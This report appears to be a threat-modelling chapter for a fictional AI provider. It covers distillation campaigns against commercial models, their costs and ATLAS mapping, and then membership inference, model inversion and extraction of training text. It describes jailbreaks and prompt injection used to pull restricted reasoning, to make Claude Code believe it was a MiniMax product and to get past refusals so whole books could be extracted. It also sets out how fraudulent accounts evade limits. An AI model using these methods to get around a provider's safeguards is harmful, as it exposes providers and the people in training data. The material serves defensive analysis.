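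Benchmark scores can't show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' abilities. On an index that combines more than 50 tests, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineering has improved and that such figures can't separate the effect of better engineering from the effect of distillation. Access to chips also affects the gap. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, argues that export restrictions on chips are the most effective tool the US has, and notes that DeepSeek puts its V4 model three to six months behind the leaders. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the teacher's answers, but the accused companies have little reason to publish the result.

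On balance, the evidence suggests that distillation is a valuable shortcut for a developer that can already do the rest of the work. Lambert doubts that it is crucial overall but thinks it is probably very useful when a model enters a new field, citing as an example a physics benchmark on which US developers are far ahead. Larkmoor is therefore most exposed where its model outperforms any model a rival could download for free. If its model has no such lead, a rival gains little by paying for its answers.

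### What a campaign costs

The 16 million exchanges allow a rough estimate. If each produced 3,000 tokens of output, the total would be 48 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $15 per million, they would cost

16,000,000 × 3,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $720,000

Prices differ severalfold between models, so repeating the calculation requires the current price of the specific model. The length of each exchange is even less certain. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which is plausible for long programming tasks.

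| Output tokens per exchange | Total tokens | At $5 per million | At $15 per million | At $25 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 48 billion | $240,000 | $720,000 | $1.2 million |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | $800,000 | $2.4 million | $4 million |
| 25,000 | 400 billion | $2 million | $6 million | $10 million |

The length of an exchange affects the result most, changing it by a factor of eight, while the price changes it by a factor of five. The table also leaves out the cost of input tokens. If each exchange sent 20,000 tokens of code and earlier conversation at $3 per million, that would add $960,000, more than the output costs in the first estimate. Where a provider charges for hidden reasoning, the attacker also pays for tokens it can't train on. But an attacker who buys through a transfer station may pay far less than the retail price.

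For comparison, Just Security puts R1's reported training cost at roughly $6 million and says leading US developers invest billions in computing for training. The first estimate is 12% of the R1 figure, and the highest estimate at $15 per million equals that figure. Reported training costs often exclude staff, equipment and failed experiments, and the attacker still has to pay for its own training. Even so, no figure in the table would deter a developer that has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

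A narrower campaign costs much less. Collecting 10,000-token answers to a million prompts would cost $150,000 at $15 per million tokens. A hundred accounts, each limited to 10,000 queries a day, could collect them in one day, compared with about ten months to extract the last layer. Such a limit therefore protects the parameters reasonably well but does almost nothing to stop the abilities from being copied.

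### What a copy lacks

A distilled copy misses abilities that the attacker's prompts did not cover. A rival that collected a million software repairs from Larkmoor would gain little of its skill in translation. Reuters reports that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for computing power, though it can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

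A copy can match or beat the original in the areas it covers. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus so well. A rival could likewise surpass Larkmoor by combining Larkmoor's answers with better training. Microsoft argues that distilled models are harder to steer, but it was explaining its own choice of method.

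The copy also stops improving when the supply of answers ends. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports an argument by White House science adviser Michael Kratsios that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time as detection improves. Better detection would hurt a developer that depended on distillation for each new model, but existing student models would keep what they had already learned.

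Distillation does not copy safeguards that run outside the model's weights, such as request filters, logging and account bans. Refusals are part of the model's behaviour, so a student can learn them, but only if the attacker's prompts provoke refusals and the attacker keeps them in the training data. Someone collecting software repairs would see few refusals and would probably discard those as failed answers. The student may still refuse some requests because its original developer trained it to, but further training can weaken this tendency.

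There is little direct evidence of how far distillation can copy abilities. Just Security cites research suggesting that distilled models can keep substantial abilities with weaker limits on their use. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, from the interpretability company CTGT, reports that an open OpenAI model trained with DeepSeek as its teacher did not take on DeepSeek's political censorship. But CTGT trained the student only on short corrections at the points where its reasoning went wrong, so it had little chance to pick up the censorship. Training on a million complete answers could produce a different result.

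Larkmoor could test this by distilling its model into a small open one, then sending the same forbidden requests to its own model and to the small model before and after distillation. If the small model refuses less often after distillation, Larkmoor has a reason besides lost sales to make copying difficult, because it cannot switch off or fix a rival's model that helps with those requests.

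## A worked case: the distillation campaigns reported since 2024

Larkmoor's rival is fictional, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported real attempts to distil their models without permission. In September 2026 three US security agencies named six Chinese companies as responsible. These reports are the best public evidence of what such a campaign looks like, but most of that evidence comes from the accusers. A team that uses it in a threat model should therefore judge separately what happened, who did it and what they gained.

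### Anthropic's account

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. In February 2026 it reported that three Chinese developers had bypassed this restriction with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, using proxy services that resell access to leading models.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | What linked the traffic to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
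| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, using and coordinating tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

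Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions. It used request metadata, which is the information that travels with a prompt, such as the network address it came from. It also compared addresses across accounts, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

MiniMax made nearly four fifths of the 16 million exchanges, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three, made less than 1%, so the total is a poor measure of DeepSeek's activity. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, so it could follow the campaign from the collection of answers to the launch of the finished model.

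In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. This produced reasoning traces in bulk, though Claude reconstructed the steps afterwards.

The average account made about 670 exchanges. A Larkmoor customer could make that many in one day and use less than 7% of a 10,000-query daily limit. The number varied widely, because Moonshot used hundreds of accounts rather than thousands. If it used 500, they averaged about 6,800 exchanges each over the whole campaign, still less than one day's allowance at Larkmoor.

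### Reports from OpenAI, Google and the US government

OpenAI told the US Congress that DeepSeek was still distilling OpenAI's models, according to the Japanese security writer 三村 (2026) in *米政府、中国AI企業6社の「産業規模の蒸留」を名指し DeepSeek・Moonshot・Alibabaなど*. In *The Model Was Not Breached. It Was Mined*, an analysis for the threat intelligence company AlphaHunt, Wes (2026) reports that Google also stopped extraction attempts by private companies and researchers. In the activity it disclosed, Google had not seen state-linked hacking groups attack its leading models directly. This evidence supports Larkmoor naming a rival developer as the most likely attacker in its distillation statement and keeping the state-backed group for weight theft.

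On 23 April 2026 the White House published a memorandum by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accusing China of a deliberate distillation campaign. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI* quotes Kratsios as writing that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking (using prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Axios reports that Kratsios said the government would share intelligence about the campaigns, including the tactics used, with American AI companies.

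The most detailed government account is advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*, which NSA, CISA and the FBI published on 8 September 2026. The agencies allege that six companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, starting by late 2024.

| Company | Period | Models allegedly used | Abilities sought |
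|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing, agents |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT | Software engineering, customer service, images and characters |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Coding, agents |
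| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT | Reasoning |

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. SecureWorld points out that they offer no costing of their own. Suppose that each of the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic counted produced 10,000 tokens of output at $15 per million. The price would have been

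150,000 × 10,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $22,500

or 0.4% of the published figure. DeepSeek may have bought far more from other providers, and the agencies may be thinking of what it would cost to develop such data independently. But DeepSeek's known purchases from Anthropic would hardly change the $5.6 million.

### Mapping the campaigns to ATLAS

*Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the agencies mapped the campaigns to ten of the 16 ATLAS tactics, including Execution and Privilege Escalation. The six missing tactics are Reconnaissance, Initial Access, Persistence, Credential Access, Lateral Movement, and Command and Control. The last five are the tactics one would most expect in a report of a network break-in.

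Case AML.CS0056 in ATLAS covers the campaigns that Anthropic reported. PromptRiskDB's copy, *Model Distillation Campaigns Targeting Anthropic Claude*, lists seven steps under only four tactics: two under Resource Development, one each under AI Model Access and Exfiltration, and three under Impact.

The next table puts the reported steps in order. Where the case record has no matching step, the tactic is the nearest fit.

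| Step | ATLAS tactic | What appears in the provider's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Buy access from proxy services or open accounts under false details | Resource Development | New customers |
| Hide where requests come from | Defense Evasion | Requests from permitted regions |
| Send prompts through the API, a cloud partner or another intermediary | AI Model Access | Mostly ordinary queries |
| Get the model to write out reasoning that the provider restricts | Execution, Privilege Escalation | Queries that try to get past a restriction |
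| Check whether the provider has altered its answers | Discovery | Ordinary queries |
| Store the answers | Collection | Nothing further |
| Train another model on them | Exfiltration | Nothing |
| Release or use that model | Impact | Nothing |

None of these steps involves breaking into the provider's network, running the attacker's code there or keeping access to it afterwards. Some resellers sell access from stolen keys, so part of the traffic may depend on theft, but the immediate victim would be the customer whose key was stolen.

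The advisory probably uses Execution because MITRE lists prompt injection there. The agencies say that MiniMax used prompt injection to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that it was a MiniMax product. Claude Code normally runs commands on its user's computer, so this would not have put MiniMax's code on Anthropic's servers. Privilege Escalation probably refers to jailbreaks, which can get the user a forbidden answer without any new permissions on a server. If Larkmoor uses these labels, it should add "no code run on our systems". Otherwise, incident responders might rebuild servers that were never compromised.

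The absence of Persistence is more debatable. Anthropic describes proxy networks that replace each account it bans, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The campaign therefore survives the bans, and surviving interruptions is the purpose of persistence as MITRE defines it. But the replacement accounts come from a business outside the provider's network, so Anthropic has no hidden program to find and delete and has to keep making access harder to replace.

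Exfiltration also fits only loosely. MITRE defines it as stealing data "from your network", but the provider sent these answers to a paying customer. Under Impact, Larkmoor should record one step as a direct consequence, the sales Anthropic loses when a rival acquires Claude's abilities cheaply. It should record the other two, misuse of the copies and harm to their users, as possible consequences, because both depend on the copies lacking Claude's safeguards, and there is little direct evidence that they do.

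The agencies also describe four behaviours that they say ATLAS does not cover. In SecureWorld's summary, these are:

- getting round regional and subscription limits by sharing pools of accounts;
- sending requests for many models and providers through one central system;
- automatically removing identifying details from requests;
- choosing routes systematically to reduce costs.

All four concern how an attacker organises many requests, while an ATLAS technique usually describes one kind of step. Two are also normal business practice. A company that buys from several AI providers may well route its requests centrally and pick the cheapest model for each job. If MITRE added these behaviours as techniques, analysts would need other evidence before treating them as signs of an attack.

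Pogorelec also counts transfer stations among the methods that ATLAS lacks. But the case record covers commercial proxy services under Resource Development, so Larkmoor can use that label for a reseller of this kind.

### Testing the attribution

Outsiders cannot check most of the attribution. 三村 notes that the agencies have not published the raw access logs or full technical data behind it, or the total requests and tokens for every company. Even the match between MiniMax's traffic and its public product plans is hard to check, because Anthropic's announcement gives no dates for the traffic.

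The advisory gives some support to Anthropic's account, but the two are not fully independent. According to SecureWorld, the agencies cite industry disclosures about proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts, which resemble Anthropic's own findings. The agencies also give details that Anthropic did not, such as MiniMax's use of Claude Code for its own software development. This suggests they had other information, though it may have come from the providers.

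The same detail makes the count less certain, because the 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax may include ordinary use as well as distillation. A MiniMax engineer who asks Claude Code to fix a bug is breaking Anthropic's regional restrictions, but is not necessarily collecting training data. Anthropic looked for patterns that differed from normal use, which reduces the problem. It also says that at least one proxy network mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so separating the two takes judgement.

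Anthropic also had a motive to publicise the campaigns. It supports restrictions on chip exports to China and used the same announcement to argue for them. But admitting that thousands of fraudulent accounts got past its checks is embarrassing for a company that sells itself on safety. The claim that large, coordinated campaigns took place therefore seems well supported. The exact counts are less certain, and public evidence does not show how much the campaigns improved the finished models.

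The claim about the Chinese government is weaker. The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as tacitly encouraged by Beijing, which goes further than awareness. The difference affects estimates of an attacker's budget. Wes argues that a state sponsor may accept costs that would deter a commercial company, but Larkmoor should not assume an unlimited budget based only on likely government awareness.

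### The models that came out after R1

At least one part of the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory cannot be right as written. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them came out after DeepSeek had released both V3 (December 2024) and R1 (20 January 2025).

| Model on the list | Public release | Available before R1? |
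|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not match the names of any OpenAI models. They may refer to GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or to the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

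The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released further versions of V3 from August. Those updates could have drawn on several of the models in the table. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September, which is hard to reconcile with a campaign that ended in mid-2025, so either the period or the list is wrong.

Other entries have similar problems. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but M2 came out a few weeks before Gemini 3 Pro, so they may again mean an updated version of M2. They repeat the charge that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5, although the two models were released only two weeks apart. Moonshot's list includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for the same model.

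These errors make the list unreliable as evidence of how DeepSeek built the original R1. They do not show that DeepSeek avoided American models, since an analyst may have taken a list of every model DeepSeek queried over a longer period and attached it to the company's two most famous products. SecureWorld and CyberScoop both repeat the list without comparing the dates, so their reports add no support for the claim.

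### The replies

China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory a day after its publication. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the ministry said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and described distillation as a neutral, widely used technique. The foreign ministry called the accusations slander and attributed China's progress to its own innovation, according to 三村.

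The neutrality argument is correct but does not address the main charge. The US agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to the false accounts, the evasion of regional restrictions and the breach of the providers' terms. The ministry's denial of the facts would be a better defence if true, but the public can't test it without the unpublished logs that the accusation depends on.

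The Moonshot employee's point about the release dates of Kimi K3 and Fable 5 is the most specific company response, but it does not address the campaign Anthropic had reported in February.

Critics also accuse the American developers of hypocrisy. CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing such companies for training on their work without permission, and that AI companies commonly distil other systems for legitimate purposes. The comparison has some moral force, because the developers defend learning from other people's work but object when someone learns from theirs. The cases differ in that using a false account deceives the seller, while many of the authors had no contract with the developer. This difference does not obviously make the authors' complaint weaker.

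The hypocrisy charge changes little about Larkmoor's exposure in a threat model. It matters more to how courts, regulators and the public may respond to Larkmoor. If Larkmoor trained on disputed material, its lawyers should know that before it accuses a rival.

### Theft, breach of contract or competition

The dispute is largely about permission. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes "adversarial distillation" from distillation that developers authorise. That distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle whether distilling without permission is theft, breach of contract or competition. The answer affects who handles the problem at Larkmoor, what evidence they keep and how far they may go in response.

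If Larkmoor treats the distillation as theft, the security team will handle it much like an intrusion. It will preserve logs, consider reporting it to the authorities and share information with other providers. It may also accept controls that inconvenience honest customers. The legal basis is uncertain. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that American companies and officials think adversarial distillation may break US law. But Larkmoor still has its model, and it sold the answers. US courts have refused copyright to works without a human author, so Larkmoor may not own what its model writes. Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, which fits hidden reasoning better than answers available to any customer.

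The US government has also responded differently to theft and distillation. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, Axios reports. According to 三村, the September advisory contains no sanctions, export bans or additions to the Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to named foreign organisations. It asks providers to detect the campaigns, alter their answers to suspected distillers and share information.

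A breach of contract is easier to define if Larkmoor's terms forbid training competing models on its answers. Larkmoor would need to prove who opened each account and which terms they accepted. If the rival bought access through a reseller, it may never have agreed to Larkmoor's terms. The reseller's contract should therefore require it to identify its customers and pass the restriction on to them. Suing a company in another country may be slow or pointless, and the main remedy would often be to close the accounts.

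Some distillation is ordinary competition. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Anyone may download that model and train another on its answers without opening an account. If Larkmoor's terms also allowed training on its answers, distillation would be a business risk rather than an attack. That risk would almost certainly materialise, and Larkmoor would respond by changing its prices, terms or the information in its answers.

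The reported campaigns are best described as breach of contract, though the deception involved justifies bringing in the security team. Wes proposes calling collection malicious only when it is coordinated, concealed, evasive, and aimed at distinctive abilities on an industrial scale. Larkmoor could start with a simpler test and treat distillation as an attack when a customer lies about its identity or evades a limit. A large customer that uses its own name and follows the terms would then not count as an attacker, however many queries it sends.

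### Larkmoor's incident record

Larkmoor can now cite the campaigns in its threat model as outside evidence for the rival developer's goal. It should record the allegations separately from the conclusions it draws from them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | Abilities in reasoning, coding and tool use, as answers for training another model |
| Purpose | To develop a competing model faster and at lower cost |
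| Access | API accounts, cloud partners and resellers |
| Reported scale | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, on one provider's systems |
| ATLAS labels, release 2026.07 | AI Model Inference API Access, Extract AI Model, AI Intellectual Property Theft |
| Break-in, code execution or foothold | None reported on the provider's systems |
| Confidence that large campaigns took place | High |
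| Confidence in the companies named | Moderate, because the logs are private |
| Confidence in state involvement | Low for direction, moderate for awareness |
| Confidence in the gain to the finished models | Low |

Given this record, Larkmoor should broaden its first goal statement, which said that the rival needed "one or more API accounts", to include access through the reseller and the cloud partner. The reseller already serves 8,000 users whom Larkmoor cannot tell apart, so the rival could hide a campaign among them without opening any accounts at Larkmoor.

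The reported scale also calls for a larger test case than the hundred hostile accounts Larkmoor had been using to estimate its exposure. A network of 24,000 accounts would be 2.4% of its customers and, at 50 queries per account per day, would collect a million answers in 20 hours.

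## Estimating what a model reveals about its training data

Some attackers are less interested in a model's abilities than in the text it was trained on. They may want a patient's letter, an unpublished manuscript, or proof that a developer used their books. An intruder could copy the dataset from storage, and a carelessly built application could disclose the files connected to it. An attacker who can only query the model has three other methods.

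| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A complete record | Whether the record was in the training data |
| Model inversion | Scores for a label or prediction, sometimes with part of a record | What a typical input looks like, or a likely value for the missing part |
| Training data extraction | Often the opening words of a passage | The passage itself, exactly or nearly so |

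### Testing whether a record was in the training data

A model usually predicts the records it trained on better than new ones. The simplest membership test therefore measures the model's loss on a record and flags the record as training data if the loss is low. This also flags new records that are easy to predict, such as a birthday card with the usual greeting.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, dealt with this by estimating how a model would treat the same record if it had never seen it. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, has four steps:

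1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, so that half of them see the record and half do not.
2. Note the probability *p* that each model gives to the record's correct label, and convert it to φ = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because these values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from the models that saw the record ("in") and another to the rest ("out").
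4. Query the target model and compare the heights of the two curves at its value of φ:

Λ = *f*ᵢₙ(φ) / *f*ₒᵤₜ(φ)

Suppose the "in" values average 4 and the "out" values average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target's value is 4 (a probability of 98.2%), Λ is about 7.4, so this result is 7.4 times as likely if the target was trained on the record as if it was not. For an easier record, the "in" and "out" values might both average 4, and the same result would then give no evidence about whether the record was in the training data. The attacker flags a record when Λ exceeds a threshold, and raises the threshold to get fewer false positives.

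### Why average accuracy misleads

Two tests for whether people's data was used in training (whether they are "members") can have the same average accuracy even though only one exposes anyone. Among 100,000 people, for example, one test might identify 100 with certainty and guess about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate (the share of members that a test flags) at a very low false positive rate (the share of non-members that it flags).

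Against a model that classified small images, the simple loss test was right about 60% of the time on average, but it found none of the training-set members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. LiRA did better, though its results varied widely between datasets.

| Data | Average accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (pictures, 10 classes) | 63.8% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (pictures, 100 classes) | 82.6% | 27.6% |
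| WikiText-103 (text, small GPT-2 model) | 65.6% | 1.4% |

At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the attacker identifies only a sixth as many of the text model's training examples as of the CIFAR-10 model's, even though the attack's average accuracy is slightly higher on the text model.

### A worked example at Larkmoor

Suppose Larkmoor's training data includes letters about 1,000 patients who took part in a drug trial for a rare disease. The letters do not mention the trial. A data broker has letters about 100,000 patients, including these 1,000, and wants to know who took part. If the broker's test has a 5% true positive rate and a 0.1% false positive rate, it flags

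1,000 × 5% = 50 members

99,000 × 0.1% = 99 non-members

Only 50 of the 149 accusations, about a third, are right. The next table keeps the true positive rate at 5% and varies the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 990 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| 0.01% | 50 | 10 | 83% |

All three tests have an average accuracy of about 52% if members and non-members count equally, so readers cannot tell a nearly useless test from a dangerous one by that figure.

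The share of members among the candidates matters just as much. If half of the 100,000 patients had been in the trial, the test with a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 2,500 members and 50 non-members, so 98% of the patients it flagged would be members.

A flag raises the estimated chance that a patient was in the trial from 1% to 34%. That is weak proof, but an insurer might still act on it. This could harm even the 99 people whom the test wrongly flags, whose letters Larkmoor never had. An author who wants to show that Larkmoor trained on a particular book would need stronger evidence.

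### Membership tests on language models

The broker probably could not achieve a 5% true positive rate against a large language model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to test how well LiRA works on them. They measured success by AUC, which is the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The results below are for models trained once on each text, with 128 reference models per attack.

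| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1.02 billion | 0.553 |

Hayes and colleagues found that larger models leaked more when the dataset stayed the same size, but were not consistently easier to attack when the amount of training data grew with them. Repeating the data also helped the attacker. The attack's AUC against a model with 44 million parameters was 0.620 after one pass through the training data, but 0.744 after two passes through half as much.

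Some earlier papers reported AUCs of around 0.8 on language models. Many of them used text from before a model's training cutoff as members and later text as non-members, so the attacks may have detected the age of the text rather than membership. Attacks that use no reference models take less compute but often do little better than guessing.

Larkmoor's model is about 400 times the size of the largest one in these experiments, so the results are only a rough guide. To run LiRA against Larkmoor, the broker would have to train many comparable models, which would be extremely expensive, or use much smaller ones. LiRA also needs the probability that Larkmoor's model gives to each record, which an API that returns only text does not provide.

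A customised model is more exposed. If Larkmoor fine-tuned a model for a hospital with several passes over a few thousand letters, reference models would take less compute to train and the repetition would make the test more accurate. Larkmoor can check for this exposure without mounting an attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. A ratio well above 1 would be a reason to stop training earlier or run the full test.

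### Reconstructing inputs from scores

Model inversion works best on models that return scores. An attacker might send a face recognition model a picture of random dots and ask how well it matches "Alice". The attacker then changes the picture slightly, keeps any change that raises the score, and repeats this until the picture resembles her.

Model inversion shows the attacker what the model associates with a label. If the label covers one person, the result may be enough to recognise her, but if the label is "dog", the attacker gets something like a generic dog. Vassilev and colleagues note that inversion produces images similar to the training images but cannot directly reconstruct them.

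Some attacks reconstruct individual records, but they need far more access. Vassilev and colleagues describe one in which the attacker already knows every training record except the one being reconstructed, and another that uses the model's parameters.

Attribute inference is a related attack in which the attacker works out one missing detail about a person. Suppose a clinic's model predicts a drug dose from a patient's age, weight and a genetic marker. An attacker who knows a patient's age, weight and actual dose can try each possible marker and see which one makes the model predict that dose. This could work equally well on a patient whose record was never in the training data, because it relies on the medical relationship the model learned. Deleting a patient's record would therefore not protect her, and the clinic would have to restrict who can use the model or make its answers less precise.

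Larkmoor's API returns text, not a score for each person, so model inversion can rank low in Larkmoor's threat model. A customer who builds a classifier on Larkmoor's model and publishes the classifier's scores should assess the inversion risk separately.

### What makes a passage extractable

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a training passage if it gives the passage an unusually high probability, which indicates that its weights hold information about the passage. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage, which may be impossible in practice even if the model has memorised it.

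The standard test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the other 50 exactly. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens:

*P* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*₅₀

If every token has a probability of 90%, *P* is only about 0.5%, and an attacker would need about 450 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing the passage once. At 99% per token, *P* is 61% and three attempts are enough for the same chance. Small increases in per-token probability can therefore make a passage much easier to extract.

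Repetition in the training data is one cause of that certainty. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft's Phi 4 on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, and it could complete only a few widely copied quotations in the book, including some from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

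How much a model memorises also depends on its size. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had memorised most of the same book, while the version with 8 billion had memorised much less. But models of similar size can differ widely. The larger Llama could reproduce about 49% of *The Alchemist* in short pieces, compared with 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for a Qwen model.

Prompting with a longer passage from the original text also extracts more of it. With a 50-token prompt, the larger Llama could complete passages covering about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. With 800 tokens, this rose to nearly 80%. An attacker who already has much of a document can therefore extract more of the rest, which is a particular concern for leaked drafts and partly redacted files.

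### Extracting books from open and commercial models

In 2021 researchers extracted training passages from GPT-2, which showed that such extraction was possible. In 2023 researchers extracted training text from ChatGPT, including one verbatim passage of just over 4,000 characters. Neither result showed how much of a particular work a model had memorised.

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues measured this for 200 books and 14 open-weight models. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and calculated the probability that the model would complete the second half from the first. The next table gives the share of each book covered by passages that a model would complete at least 1% or 50% of the time.

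| Model | First *Harry Potter* book, at least 1% | First *Harry Potter* book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three models trained on a collection that contains both *Sandman Slim* and the *Harry Potter* book. Most of the books in the study resembled *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B's average extraction rate on random passages from the collection was only about 0.6%, even though it had memorised a few books almost completely. Given just "Mr. and Mrs. D", the model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book.

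Commercial models are harder to test because outsiders cannot see their probabilities and the models may refuse to reproduce books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on 13 books in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model a short opening passage, then repeatedly asked it to continue. Two models complied at once, and the researchers used automated trial and error to get past the other two models' refusals. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Their best results for the first *Harry Potter* book follow.

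| Model | Share of the book extracted | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so the table is not a fair ranking. Most of their other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, although Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. The companies have since released newer models, and these figures may not apply to them.

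The number of queries is more useful to Larkmoor. Extracting the book from Claude took fewer than 750 queries, including the initial attempts to get past its refusals. Larkmoor's daily limit of 10,000 queries per account would not prevent that.

### Telling memorisation from good guessing

A capable model can sometimes produce a real sentence that it never saw. Cooper and colleagues showed this in 2026 using an earlier method that searches for a prompt to make a model output a chosen sentence. The method worked on a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and on a basketball player's remark from the 2026 NBA Finals, which took place long after the model was trained.

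They recommend comparing training passages with similar text that the model cannot have seen. If the tester scores *N* unseen passages by how readily the model generates them, the test result for a suspected training passage is

(1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

If none of 999 unseen passages scores as high as the suspected one, the result is 0.1%. Flagging only passages with results that low keeps the false positive rate at or below 0.1%. This is also a membership test, since a model cannot have memorised text that was not in its training data. Someone who tests 100,000 passages this way should still expect up to about a hundred false positives, as the broker did.

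Short matches need the most care because a model can sometimes complete passages it never saw in training. When the ending was ten tokens long, the open model OLMo 2 32B exactly completed 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and 1.8% of unseen ones, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

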